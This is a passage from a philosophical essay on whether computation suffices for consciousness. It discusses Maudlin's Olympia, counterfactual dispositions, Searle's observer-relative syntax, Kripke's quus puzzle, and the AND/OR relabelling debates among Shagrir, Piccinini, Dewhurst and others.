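A parity checker can be built on the same plan. A machine stamps O, E, E, O while five copies of Vera sleep beside it, one for each digit and one to continue if the row is longer. If the second digit were a 0, an alarm would wake the second Vera, who would stop the machine and continue from "odd". The sleepers ensure that the arrangement gives the right letters for any row, but none of them wakes when the row is 1101.

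Maudlin uses a pinball table to argue that even a lot of extra machinery need not change the physical activity. If somebody removes pins that the ball never comes near, the ball rolls exactly as before, although removing them would have changed its path after a different push.

He also finds much smaller ways to disable the copies. A thin piece of metal could hang between the gears of each copy without touching them, so that the gears would hit it and jam if a float ever pulled out the wooden block. Alternatively, the chains could slowly rust until they would snap if anything pulled them. The toothache would then have to stop on the day the chains became too weak, although nothing in the machine had moved differently.

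The equivalent in a brain would be cutting a connection between neurons that plays no part in what the brain is doing. Every neuron would fire as before, but the brain's table would change. Maudlin thinks researchers who recorded identical activity before and after the cut would be right to infer the same experience both times.

### Karl's plan as idle machinery

Like the copies of Klara, Karl's plan does nothing on the actual run but affects what would happen on a different run. The copies supply correct responses, whereas his plan removes one, so it is even more like the piece of metal between the gears than they are.

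Whether the operator is checking parity may depend on how he would respond to inputs he never receives, just as whether a bridge is safe depends partly on how it would bear loads that never cross it. There is no paradox in this, but a difficulty arises if someone's experience is also supposed to depend on those unused responses.

Suppose the worker who updates slips of paper in place of neurons plans to go home if a certain pattern comes up, but the pattern never comes up. Every slip changes just as it would have without the plan. But on a strict reading of Chalmers's criterion, she has stopped implementing the Chinese speaker's brain. If the speaker's experience of a red apple requires exactly that computation, the experience disappears when the worker makes her plan and returns if she drops it. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) makes the same point about Olympia, where connecting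 and disconnecting the motionless copies of Klara would switch consciousness on and off.

Unlike an inert piece of metal, a person's plan may be active during the computation. After the third digit of 1101, Karl might think, "One more 0 and I tear it up." The physical activity in his brain would then differ from that in Vera's. The comparison with Olympia is closest if the plan stays dormant, like an intention to buy milk that a person remembers only when they see the shop.

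### What to give up

One response is to accept that unused dispositions matter and reject the claim that experience depends only on activity. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) does this, on the grounds that a computation consists in what causes what. It also considers a computer that would malfunction if it received the wrong input. If the computer checks for wrong input at every step, it still implements some computation, which may be enough for consciousness. A machine that replays a recording checks nothing, so it has no experience.

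Karl reads every digit, so he is like the computer that could go wrong. The worker with the slips is like it too, because her computation would be very similar to the Chinese speaker's. An experience might survive such a small change, which makes the effect of her secret plan much less alarming. Maudlin's difficulty still remains, because the rusting chains eventually leave Olympia with no response to the water.

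Evidence from medicine doesn't obviously support the view that idle machinery matters to consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably block mechanisms that would otherwise have become active. They therefore change what happens in the brain. A drug that blocked only mechanisms the brain wasn't going to use would be more like Maudlin's piece of metal, and it would be surprising if it made anyone unconscious.

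Dropping the requirement for unused responses would avoid these problems, because Karl's plan and the copies of Klara would no longer matter. But the doodler would then count as checking parity, and Bishop's rock would be conscious if a bare sequence of states were enough for experience.

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, looks for the relevant dispositions in the material that does the computing. A lump of sugar in a sealed jar is soluble because of its present properties, even if it never meets water. Similarly, Klein holds that the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the material's intrinsic properties, those it has in itself, and doesn't need extra machinery at the end of a chain. A system can therefore implement a program running on some inputs but not on others.

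On this view, Karl can be checking parity on 1101 just as Vera is, even though he wouldn't be on 1001. His plan limits which rows he can handle but doesn't affect his work on the rest. The doodler presumably still isn't checking parity, even on 1101, because nothing in him responds to the digits. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* reports another of Klein's objections, that Olympia is a kind of oracle machine, which gets answers from a source instead of working them out. Somebody had to run the program beforehand to know where the arm should add water.

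*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a similar rule. An unused response counts only if the component that would produce it is also helping to produce the current state. Vera's unused responses count because she would use the same eyes and hand for 1001 as she uses for 1101. Olympia's don't, because she would need a copy of Klara that is now standing still. The paper oddly describes Olympia's arm as the idle part, although it is the active one, but the rule still excludes the copies.

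In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle also defends computational theories, arguing that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. Separating the two makes it easier to say that Karl's run on 1101 was ordinary parity checking, whatever else he was disposed to do.

Maudlin rejects the claim that running a program is enough for experience. He leaves open that a brain made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious, and that anything conscious may need a certain computational structure. But he thinks the active parts of the system must directly support its unused responses. Klein wants something close to this, and they disagree mainly about whether a theory with that requirement is still a computational theory of consciousness.

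Maudlin shares Searle's conclusion but rejects the Chinese room argument, because nobody would expect a man who worked through a toothache program by hand to get a toothache himself.

Understanding may depend more than pain does on how someone would have responded to other questions. Somebody who could answer only the Chinese questions that happened to arrive wouldn't understand Chinese. Maudlin accepts that intelligence and understanding seem more dispositional than experience, but he doesn't think this rescues the computational view. Olympia could run a conversation program, and it would be strange if moving some pieces of metal a few centimetres made her stop meaning what she said.

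### A resolve and a passing wish

Karl's plan can change which computation he implements only if he would carry it out. Vera might also wish she could tear up the sheet when she sees two 0s. If she would write the correct letter anyway, her wish doesn't change which computation she implements, however strongly she feels it.

Karl's resolve may also be only a wish. He might lose his nerve because his employer was in the room, and he would then fit Vera's two-state table despite what he believes about himself. Conversely, an operator with no plan to break the rules might always misread two 0s as one. On 1001 she would write O, O, E, one letter short, so her dispositions don't fit Vera's table either.

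Philosophers distinguish two ways of stopping a disposition from showing itself. A fink removes the disposition when something triggers it, whereas an antidote interferes after the trigger but before the usual result (Schrenk 2010, *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*). If the sight of two 0s made Karl forget the rules, that would be a fink. His plan is more like an antidote, since he would still know which letter to write but would tear up the sheet before writing it. So one could say that he has the parity checker's dispositions and that his plan would only stop them from showing themselves.

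Chalmers leaves open whether his criterion should make an exception for extraordinary circumstances. Such an exception would cover an operator who would stop work if there were a fire, but not Karl's plan, because two 0s in a row are ordinary input for which the rules specify what to write.

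## Long division and whether anyone must take the marks for numbers

Karl's plan could matter only because of what he would have done with a different row. Some philosophers think that a computation also needs somebody who takes its marks for symbols. If they are right, two systems could behave alike, and would behave alike in every other case, even though only one of them was computing.

The strongest case for this view comes from Searle's 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He begins with an account of long division that he wants to undermine. A person does long division by consciously going through the steps, and a machine goes through the same steps unconsciously. On this account, both carry out the same algorithm, so perhaps the brain carries out many others of which nobody is conscious.

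### Dividing by seven

To divide 952 by 7, a schoolchild starts with the 9, writes a 1 and has 2 left over. She puts the 2 in front of the next digit, divides 25, and goes on in the same way:

| Remainder so far | Digit read | Number she divides | Digit written | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 42 | 6 | 0 |

The answer is 136. The remainder is the state of this procedure. Division by 7 has seven possible remainders, and there are ten digits, so a list of 70 lines covers every case, however long the number is. Following one of these lines, an operator who has a remainder of 2 and reads a 5 writes a 3 and goes on with a remainder of 4. She can do this without knowing that the marks are numbers.

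The schoolchild and the operator write the same digits in the same order. The schoolchild is certainly dividing, but whether the operator is too depends on what division requires besides writing the right marks.

### Why Searle finds no symbols in physics

Searle compares computers with carburettors. Manufacturers can make a carburettor out of brass or steel, but it has to produce certain physical effects, so nobody suggests making one out of pigeons. People do suggest making computers out of pigeons, cats, mice and cheese. Searle infers that something is a computer because somebody can treat its states as 0s and 1s, not because of its physical effects. Being a 0 is not a physical property like mass, so he concludes that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", where syntax means the purely formal features of symbols.

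Searle's Chinese room argument was about what symbols mean. He now makes a different argument, that physical objects don't even have symbols in them unless somebody assigns them. He says he should have seen this ten years earlier.

Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation that required the right causes could probably exclude his word-processing wall, but he thinks the deeper problem would remain. People might find a rock shaped like a chair, but it wouldn't function as a chair until somebody used it or regarded it as one. Similarly, they might find a pattern in the brain that matched a program, but it wouldn't be a computation until somebody interpreted it.

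Searle argues that breaking a computation into simpler steps doesn't remove the need for an interpreter. Suppose a machine multiplies six by eight by repeated addition, and adds by changing 0s and 1s. Defenders of the computational view often admit that nothing in the circuit corresponds to multiplication, but insist that it really does handle 0s and 1s. Searle replies that the 0s and 1s need an interpreter just as much as the multiplication does.

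Searle makes an exception for Turing's human computer. She consciously follows the rules, and this explains what she writes, so her computation doesn't depend on an onlooker. A machine only behaves as if it were following rules. If a device replaced her, the marks might not change, but on his view the computation would exist only relative to the people who used the device.

For Searle, then, a computation depends on the operator's mind, but only on her conscious effort to go through the steps. Her idle thoughts make no difference. She doesn't have to think about numbers, since the operator with the 70-line list makes the same effort as the schoolchild. Searle also still counts the man in the Chinese room as a computer.

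Searle has trouble explaining why programs seem to make a difference to machines. People say, for example, that pressing a key had a certain effect because the computer was running the text editor vi rather than emacs. He replies that such explanations refer to the intentions of whoever programmed the machine, much as someone might explain why a novel begins as it does by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. But loading one editor rather than the other leaves the memory in a different physical state, and that difference would change what the key did even if nobody alive had heard of vi.

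### Humans who calculate

Wittgenstein's remark that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate" seems to fit Searle's contrast between the clerk and the machine. The remark is puzzling at first, because Turing appears instead to have described human calculators as machines. Shanker (2002), in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI*, explains it using another passage, in which Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates.

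Wittgenstein imagines that such a machine has come into existence by accident and produces the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over its keys. He says that mathematical signs must also have a use "in mufti", or in civilian clothes. Shanker's example is somebody who owns 25 shares worth $20 each and must therefore have $500 invested. If asked to justify this, she answers that 25 × 20 = 500 rather than counting out the certificates. If people counted and got $480, they would conclude they had miscounted, because they use the equation as a standard.

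Shanker concludes that calculation is inseparable from what he calls its normativity. To calculate is to follow a rule, which one can do correctly or incorrectly, and behavior that merely matches the rule is not enough. A gearwheel with a missing tooth is governed by the same laws of physics as a good one, and its answer is wrong only because people want the right one. Wittgenstein imagines people who find calculating machines in nature, can't open their cases and use them to make predictions. For these people, working the machines would be a kind of experiment.

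*Robots and Rule-following* (2004) attributes to Wittgenstein the related view that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. The accidental machine has no such history, though it may have exactly the same parts as one from a factory.

The operator with the 70-line list meets part of Shanker's condition. If she writes a 4 where the list gives 3, she has made a mistake that she could find by checking. This would be so even if she thought, like Karl, that the digits were a knitting pattern. But her rule is about marks, and Wittgenstein also requires the marks to have a use outside the exercise. His examples don't require her to be the one who uses them. Most of de Prony's table-makers didn't need to know what their totals were for, because the geometers who designed the work knew.

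Not everyone reads the remark about Turing as a criticism. Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, quotes the philosopher Wilfried Sieg, who thinks the remark captures what is important in Turing's analysis, namely that the analysis starts from people who calculate. On this reading, Wittgenstein was describing Turing's method and wasn't denying that machines can calculate.

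The remark then turns to games whose rules lead to nonsensical instructions, and Lupacchini explains the example that follows. Each rule on a list produces a row of digits. One rule takes its first digit from the first row, its second from the second row, and so on. If this rule is tenth on the list, the player must make the tenth digit the same as the tenth digit she is about to write. A person can see that this instruction doesn't determine a digit, whereas a machine would get stuck. But seeing this isn't a step in the procedure, so it doesn't help her continue.

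### Plus and quus

If calculating means following a rule, there must be an answer to the question of which rule the operator is following. Kripke's puzzle, which he published in 1982, makes that answer surprisingly hard to find. It uses an invented operation called quus, which gives the same result as plus unless one of the numbers is 57 or more. In that case the answer is always 5:

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
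|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 and 41 | 71 | 71 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 60 and 8 | 68 | 5 |

Suppose an operator has never added a number above 56. Her answers so far fit both plus and quus, so they can't show which one "plus" meant on her instruction sheet. A sceptic then asks what else could show it.

She might say that she had a method. Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church–Turing thesis*, quotes Kripke's example of a person who counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic asks how she knows that by "count" she meant count and not "quount". To quount a heap is to count it normally, except that the answer is 5 if somebody made the heap by joining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. If she explains counting in terms of simpler steps, the sceptic can ask the same question about those. Sprevak points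 out that the puzzle also affects the basic operations of a Turing machine, since "scan" might mean "squan".

Another answer is that she would have written 68 if anyone had asked her for 60 plus 8. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is bad at addition rather than perfect at some other operation, even though there is an operation that fits everything they would write.

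The operator's private thoughts are as open to rival readings as the marks on her sheet, so the puzzle about the marks doesn't show that her mind settles what she computes. If she thought "I am adding" while she worked, the sceptic will ask what made that thought about addition and not about quaddition. A feeling of understanding doesn't answer him, since she could have had the same feeling with either.

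Sprevak doesn't claim to solve the puzzle, but he narrows it. If something settles what an algorithm's basic terms mean, it also settles what following that algorithm involves. For the operator who divides by seven, those terms concern reading a mark, finding a line and writing another mark. Once their meanings are settled, so is which of two lists she is following, whatever she believes the lists are for.

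### One device, two labels

People can agree about what a system does with its marks and still disagree about what it does with numbers. A row of strokes isn't a number, and Rescorla (2007) notes that textbooks match strokes with numbers in different ways. Suppose an operator joins a row of two strokes to a row of three and gets a row of five. If each row stands for the number of its strokes, she has worked out that 2 + 3 = 5. But some people let one stroke stand for 0, two strokes for 1, and so on. Under that convention, she has computed 4 from 1 and 2, and her rule for any two numbers is *x* + *y* + 1.

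A simple electronic device raises the same problem. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, discusses an example by Sprevak in which a device has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. Its output is high only when both inputs are high:

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
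| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

In the third column the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. In the last column the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. The same swap works whichever gate one starts with. AND picks the smaller of its two inputs, OR picks the larger, and exchanging 0 and 1 turns the smaller into the larger:

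1 − min(*a*, *b*) = max(1 − *a*, 1 − *b*)

An operator, Vera, could do the device's job with cards. Suppose two porters each send her a black card if their door is shut and a white one if it is open. She sends her supervisors a black card if both of theirs are black, and a white one otherwise. One supervisor takes black for "yes, shut" and says she works out whether both doors are shut. Another takes white for "yes, open" and says she works out whether either door is open. The first describes her work as AND and the second as OR, but they never disagree about the doors. If Vera privately thinks that black means open, she is wrong about what the cards mean, but she still sends the supervisors the right card.

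### With meaning and without it

Shagrir holds that meaning helps to determine what a system computes. He accepts that changing what a calculator's 0s and 1s stand for, from numbers to apples and oranges for instance, would usually leave the computation the same, so he argues from a different example, a device that responds to three levels of voltage. It gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if both are low, and a medium output otherwise.

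The following version uses a clerk. Two inspectors mark each product "pass", "borderline" or "fail". The clerk writes "pass" if both passed it, "fail" if both failed it, and otherwise "borderline". A strict customer treats borderline products as failures, so a product has to satisfy both inspectors. A lenient customer treats them as passes, so it has to avoid failing only once:

| Verdicts | Clerk writes | Strict customer | Lenient customer |
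|---|---|---|---|
| pass, pass | pass | accepts | accepts |
| pass, fail | borderline | rejects | accepts |
| borderline, borderline | borderline | rejects | accepts |
| borderline, fail | borderline | rejects | accepts |
| fail, fail | fail | rejects | rejects |

The clerk's work amounts to AND for the strict customer and OR for the lenient one. The customers divide the three verdicts differently, whereas the supervisors gave opposite names to the same division. Shagrir argues that both structures are really there, and that something must determine which one counts when we say what the system is computing. He thinks this depends at least partly on what the states represent, so that low and medium belong together if they have the same content.

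Shagrir agrees that meaning doesn't affect a computer's processes. He claims only that it matters to how we classify them. He also allows that a laptop's states get their content from its designers or users. The clerk could therefore compute AND without knowing whether she was working for the strict customer.

Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, denies that meaning is needed even to classify computations. He identifies a computation by how the parts of a mechanism function, which an engineer can describe without mentioning what any state represents. According to Dewhurst, Piccinini accepts that Shagrir's device carries out several computations and that context determines which of them explains the most. He even accepts that this context can lie outside the device, but a mechanism's surroundings may help determine its function without giving its states any content.

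Dewhurst goes further and leaves AND and OR out of the computation. He treats the two-voltage device simply as one that gives 5 volts when it receives 5 and 5, and 0 volts otherwise. Its mirror image gives 0 volts only when it receives 0 and 0. Anyone who put both in the same circuit could tell them apart without deciding which voltage meant 1.

Dewhurst recognises that this has a serious drawback. If the physical details identify a computation, a device that distinguishes three voltages and one that distinguishes two can't carry out the same computation, even if people use both to add. In the extreme case, no two systems would ever carry out the same computation. A person with a pencil and a machine with transistors could not both be doing Searle's long division. Dimitri Coelho Mollo, whose proposal Shagrir discusses, avoids this by describing only how a system's types of state affect one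 another and ignoring what they consist of. The clerk and the three-voltage device would then count as carrying out the same computation. But a clerk with three verdicts and one with two would still count as computing different things, even if both worked for the strict customer.

These accounts differ mainly over which of several real patterns should be called a computation. None of them requires the operator to understand her marks. Shagrir's view comes closest to requiring that somebody understand them, at least for marks that get their meaning from users.

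### Could a mind depend on labels?

If a system's computation depends on how an observer labels it, and a mind consists in running the right computation, then a mind depends on an observer's labels. We can test this on the worker who updates slips of paper in place of a Chinese speaker's neurons. Suppose the speaker has a headache, and the worker draws a stroke for each neuron that fires and a circle for each one that doesn't. A visitor decides to read the strokes as silence and the circles as firing. No slip changes, and the worker may not even know the visitor is there.

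It is absurd that the headache could stop because the visitor had changed his mind. If a second visitor kept to the original reading, the speaker would both have a headache and not have one. The visitors' own minds would also need observers to label them, as would those observers' minds, and so on without end.

Searle would agree, because he thinks consciousness is a real feature of brains, which is why he denies it could be a matter of computation. A functionalist can accept that no mind depends on labels and reply that computation, in the sense relevant to functionalism, doesn't depend on them either.

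Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, give this reply in detail. They concede that calling a voltage 1 is a convention, but the convention doesn't make a transistor switch. Swapping a graph's axes changes a triangle's coordinates but not its angles. Ma and Kanai require anything that matters to consciousness to survive relabelling in the same way, and to show in how the system responds to interference. Vera's cards pass both tests. Changing one porter's card from black to white changes her card if the other porter's is black, and makes no difference if it is white. This is true whether people call her work AND or OR.

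Ma and Kanai also respond to Alexander Lerchner, another critic of computational theories. In Lerchner's example, a single stretch of changing voltage could stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the same music upside down and backwards, or stock prices. Ma and Kanai accept this, but reply, much as Chalmers did to Putnam's argument about the rock, that a description has to fit everything the mechanism could do, not just one sequence of events.

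Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue in *From Maps to Metabolism* that an observer is still needed to decide which physical differences count as different states and where the system ends, because physical facts alone don't determine this. They conclude that consciousness depends on physical processes such as metabolism, but leave open whether an artificial system could be conscious.

Their objection is strongest in cases like the three verdicts. Nothing the clerk writes determines whether "borderline" belongs with "pass" or with "fail". If experience depended on one grouping and not the other, a functionalist would have to explain what selects that grouping, and it can't be the customers' wishes. Ma and Kanai look for the answer in the system's own behaviour, such as the level of detail at which its present state is most informative about its next one. They admit that their two requirements don't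 show which structures matter to consciousness. The choice between groupings therefore remains a difficulty for functionalism, though exchanging two labels doesn't threaten it.

Shagrir's view that computation requires meaning doesn't refute functionalism either. As he notes, functionalists can say that a mind requires the right causal structure without calling that structure a computation. Searle can likewise reserve the word "computation" for systems that somebody interprets, but then his argument gives no reason to think that the causal structure isn't enough for a mind. He would have to return to his Chinese room argument for such a reason.

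### Müller's paradox

Nobody outside a person's head interprets her brain for her, so if her mind is a computer, its symbols must have got their meaning some other way. Müller (2009) argues in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* that they could only have had it from birth. If the mind computes with meaningful symbols, it needs them before it can start, so it can't have acquired them by computing. If it computes with meaningless symbols, it has no wishes or intentions until some of them acquire a meaning. But Müller thinks acquiring a meaning already takes an intention. He calls this a paradox of intentions.

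Müller's reason comes from theories of how words refer to things. The word "gold" has causal connections with the metal, but also with jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. He follows Putnam in holding that the word refers to the metal because speakers intend it to, so a system without intentions couldn't select the right connection.

The argument doesn't rule out that the mind is a computer, since someone could accept, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor did, that some meanings are innate. Its second half also assumes that meaningless steps can't add up to a wish. A functionalist thinks they can, and might add that a child's first wishes and first meanings develop together.

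Müller doesn't share Searle's view that computation depends on an observer. He thinks a machine can compute with symbols that mean nothing to it, and he compares such a machine to a vending machine that takes coins and delivers a can. Both act in accordance with a rule without following it in the sense that requires understanding.

This makes the man in the Chinese room an unusual example of a computer. He understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and may want to learn it. An ordinary machine has none of these advantages, so Müller concludes that it is even less likely than the man to come to understand Chinese. The operator who divides by seven has the same advantages as the man. She might get curious, notice that a 7 with no remainder always gives a 1, and guess what the list is for. But she would be relying on her curiosity and what she already knew about numbers,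 not on anything in the list.
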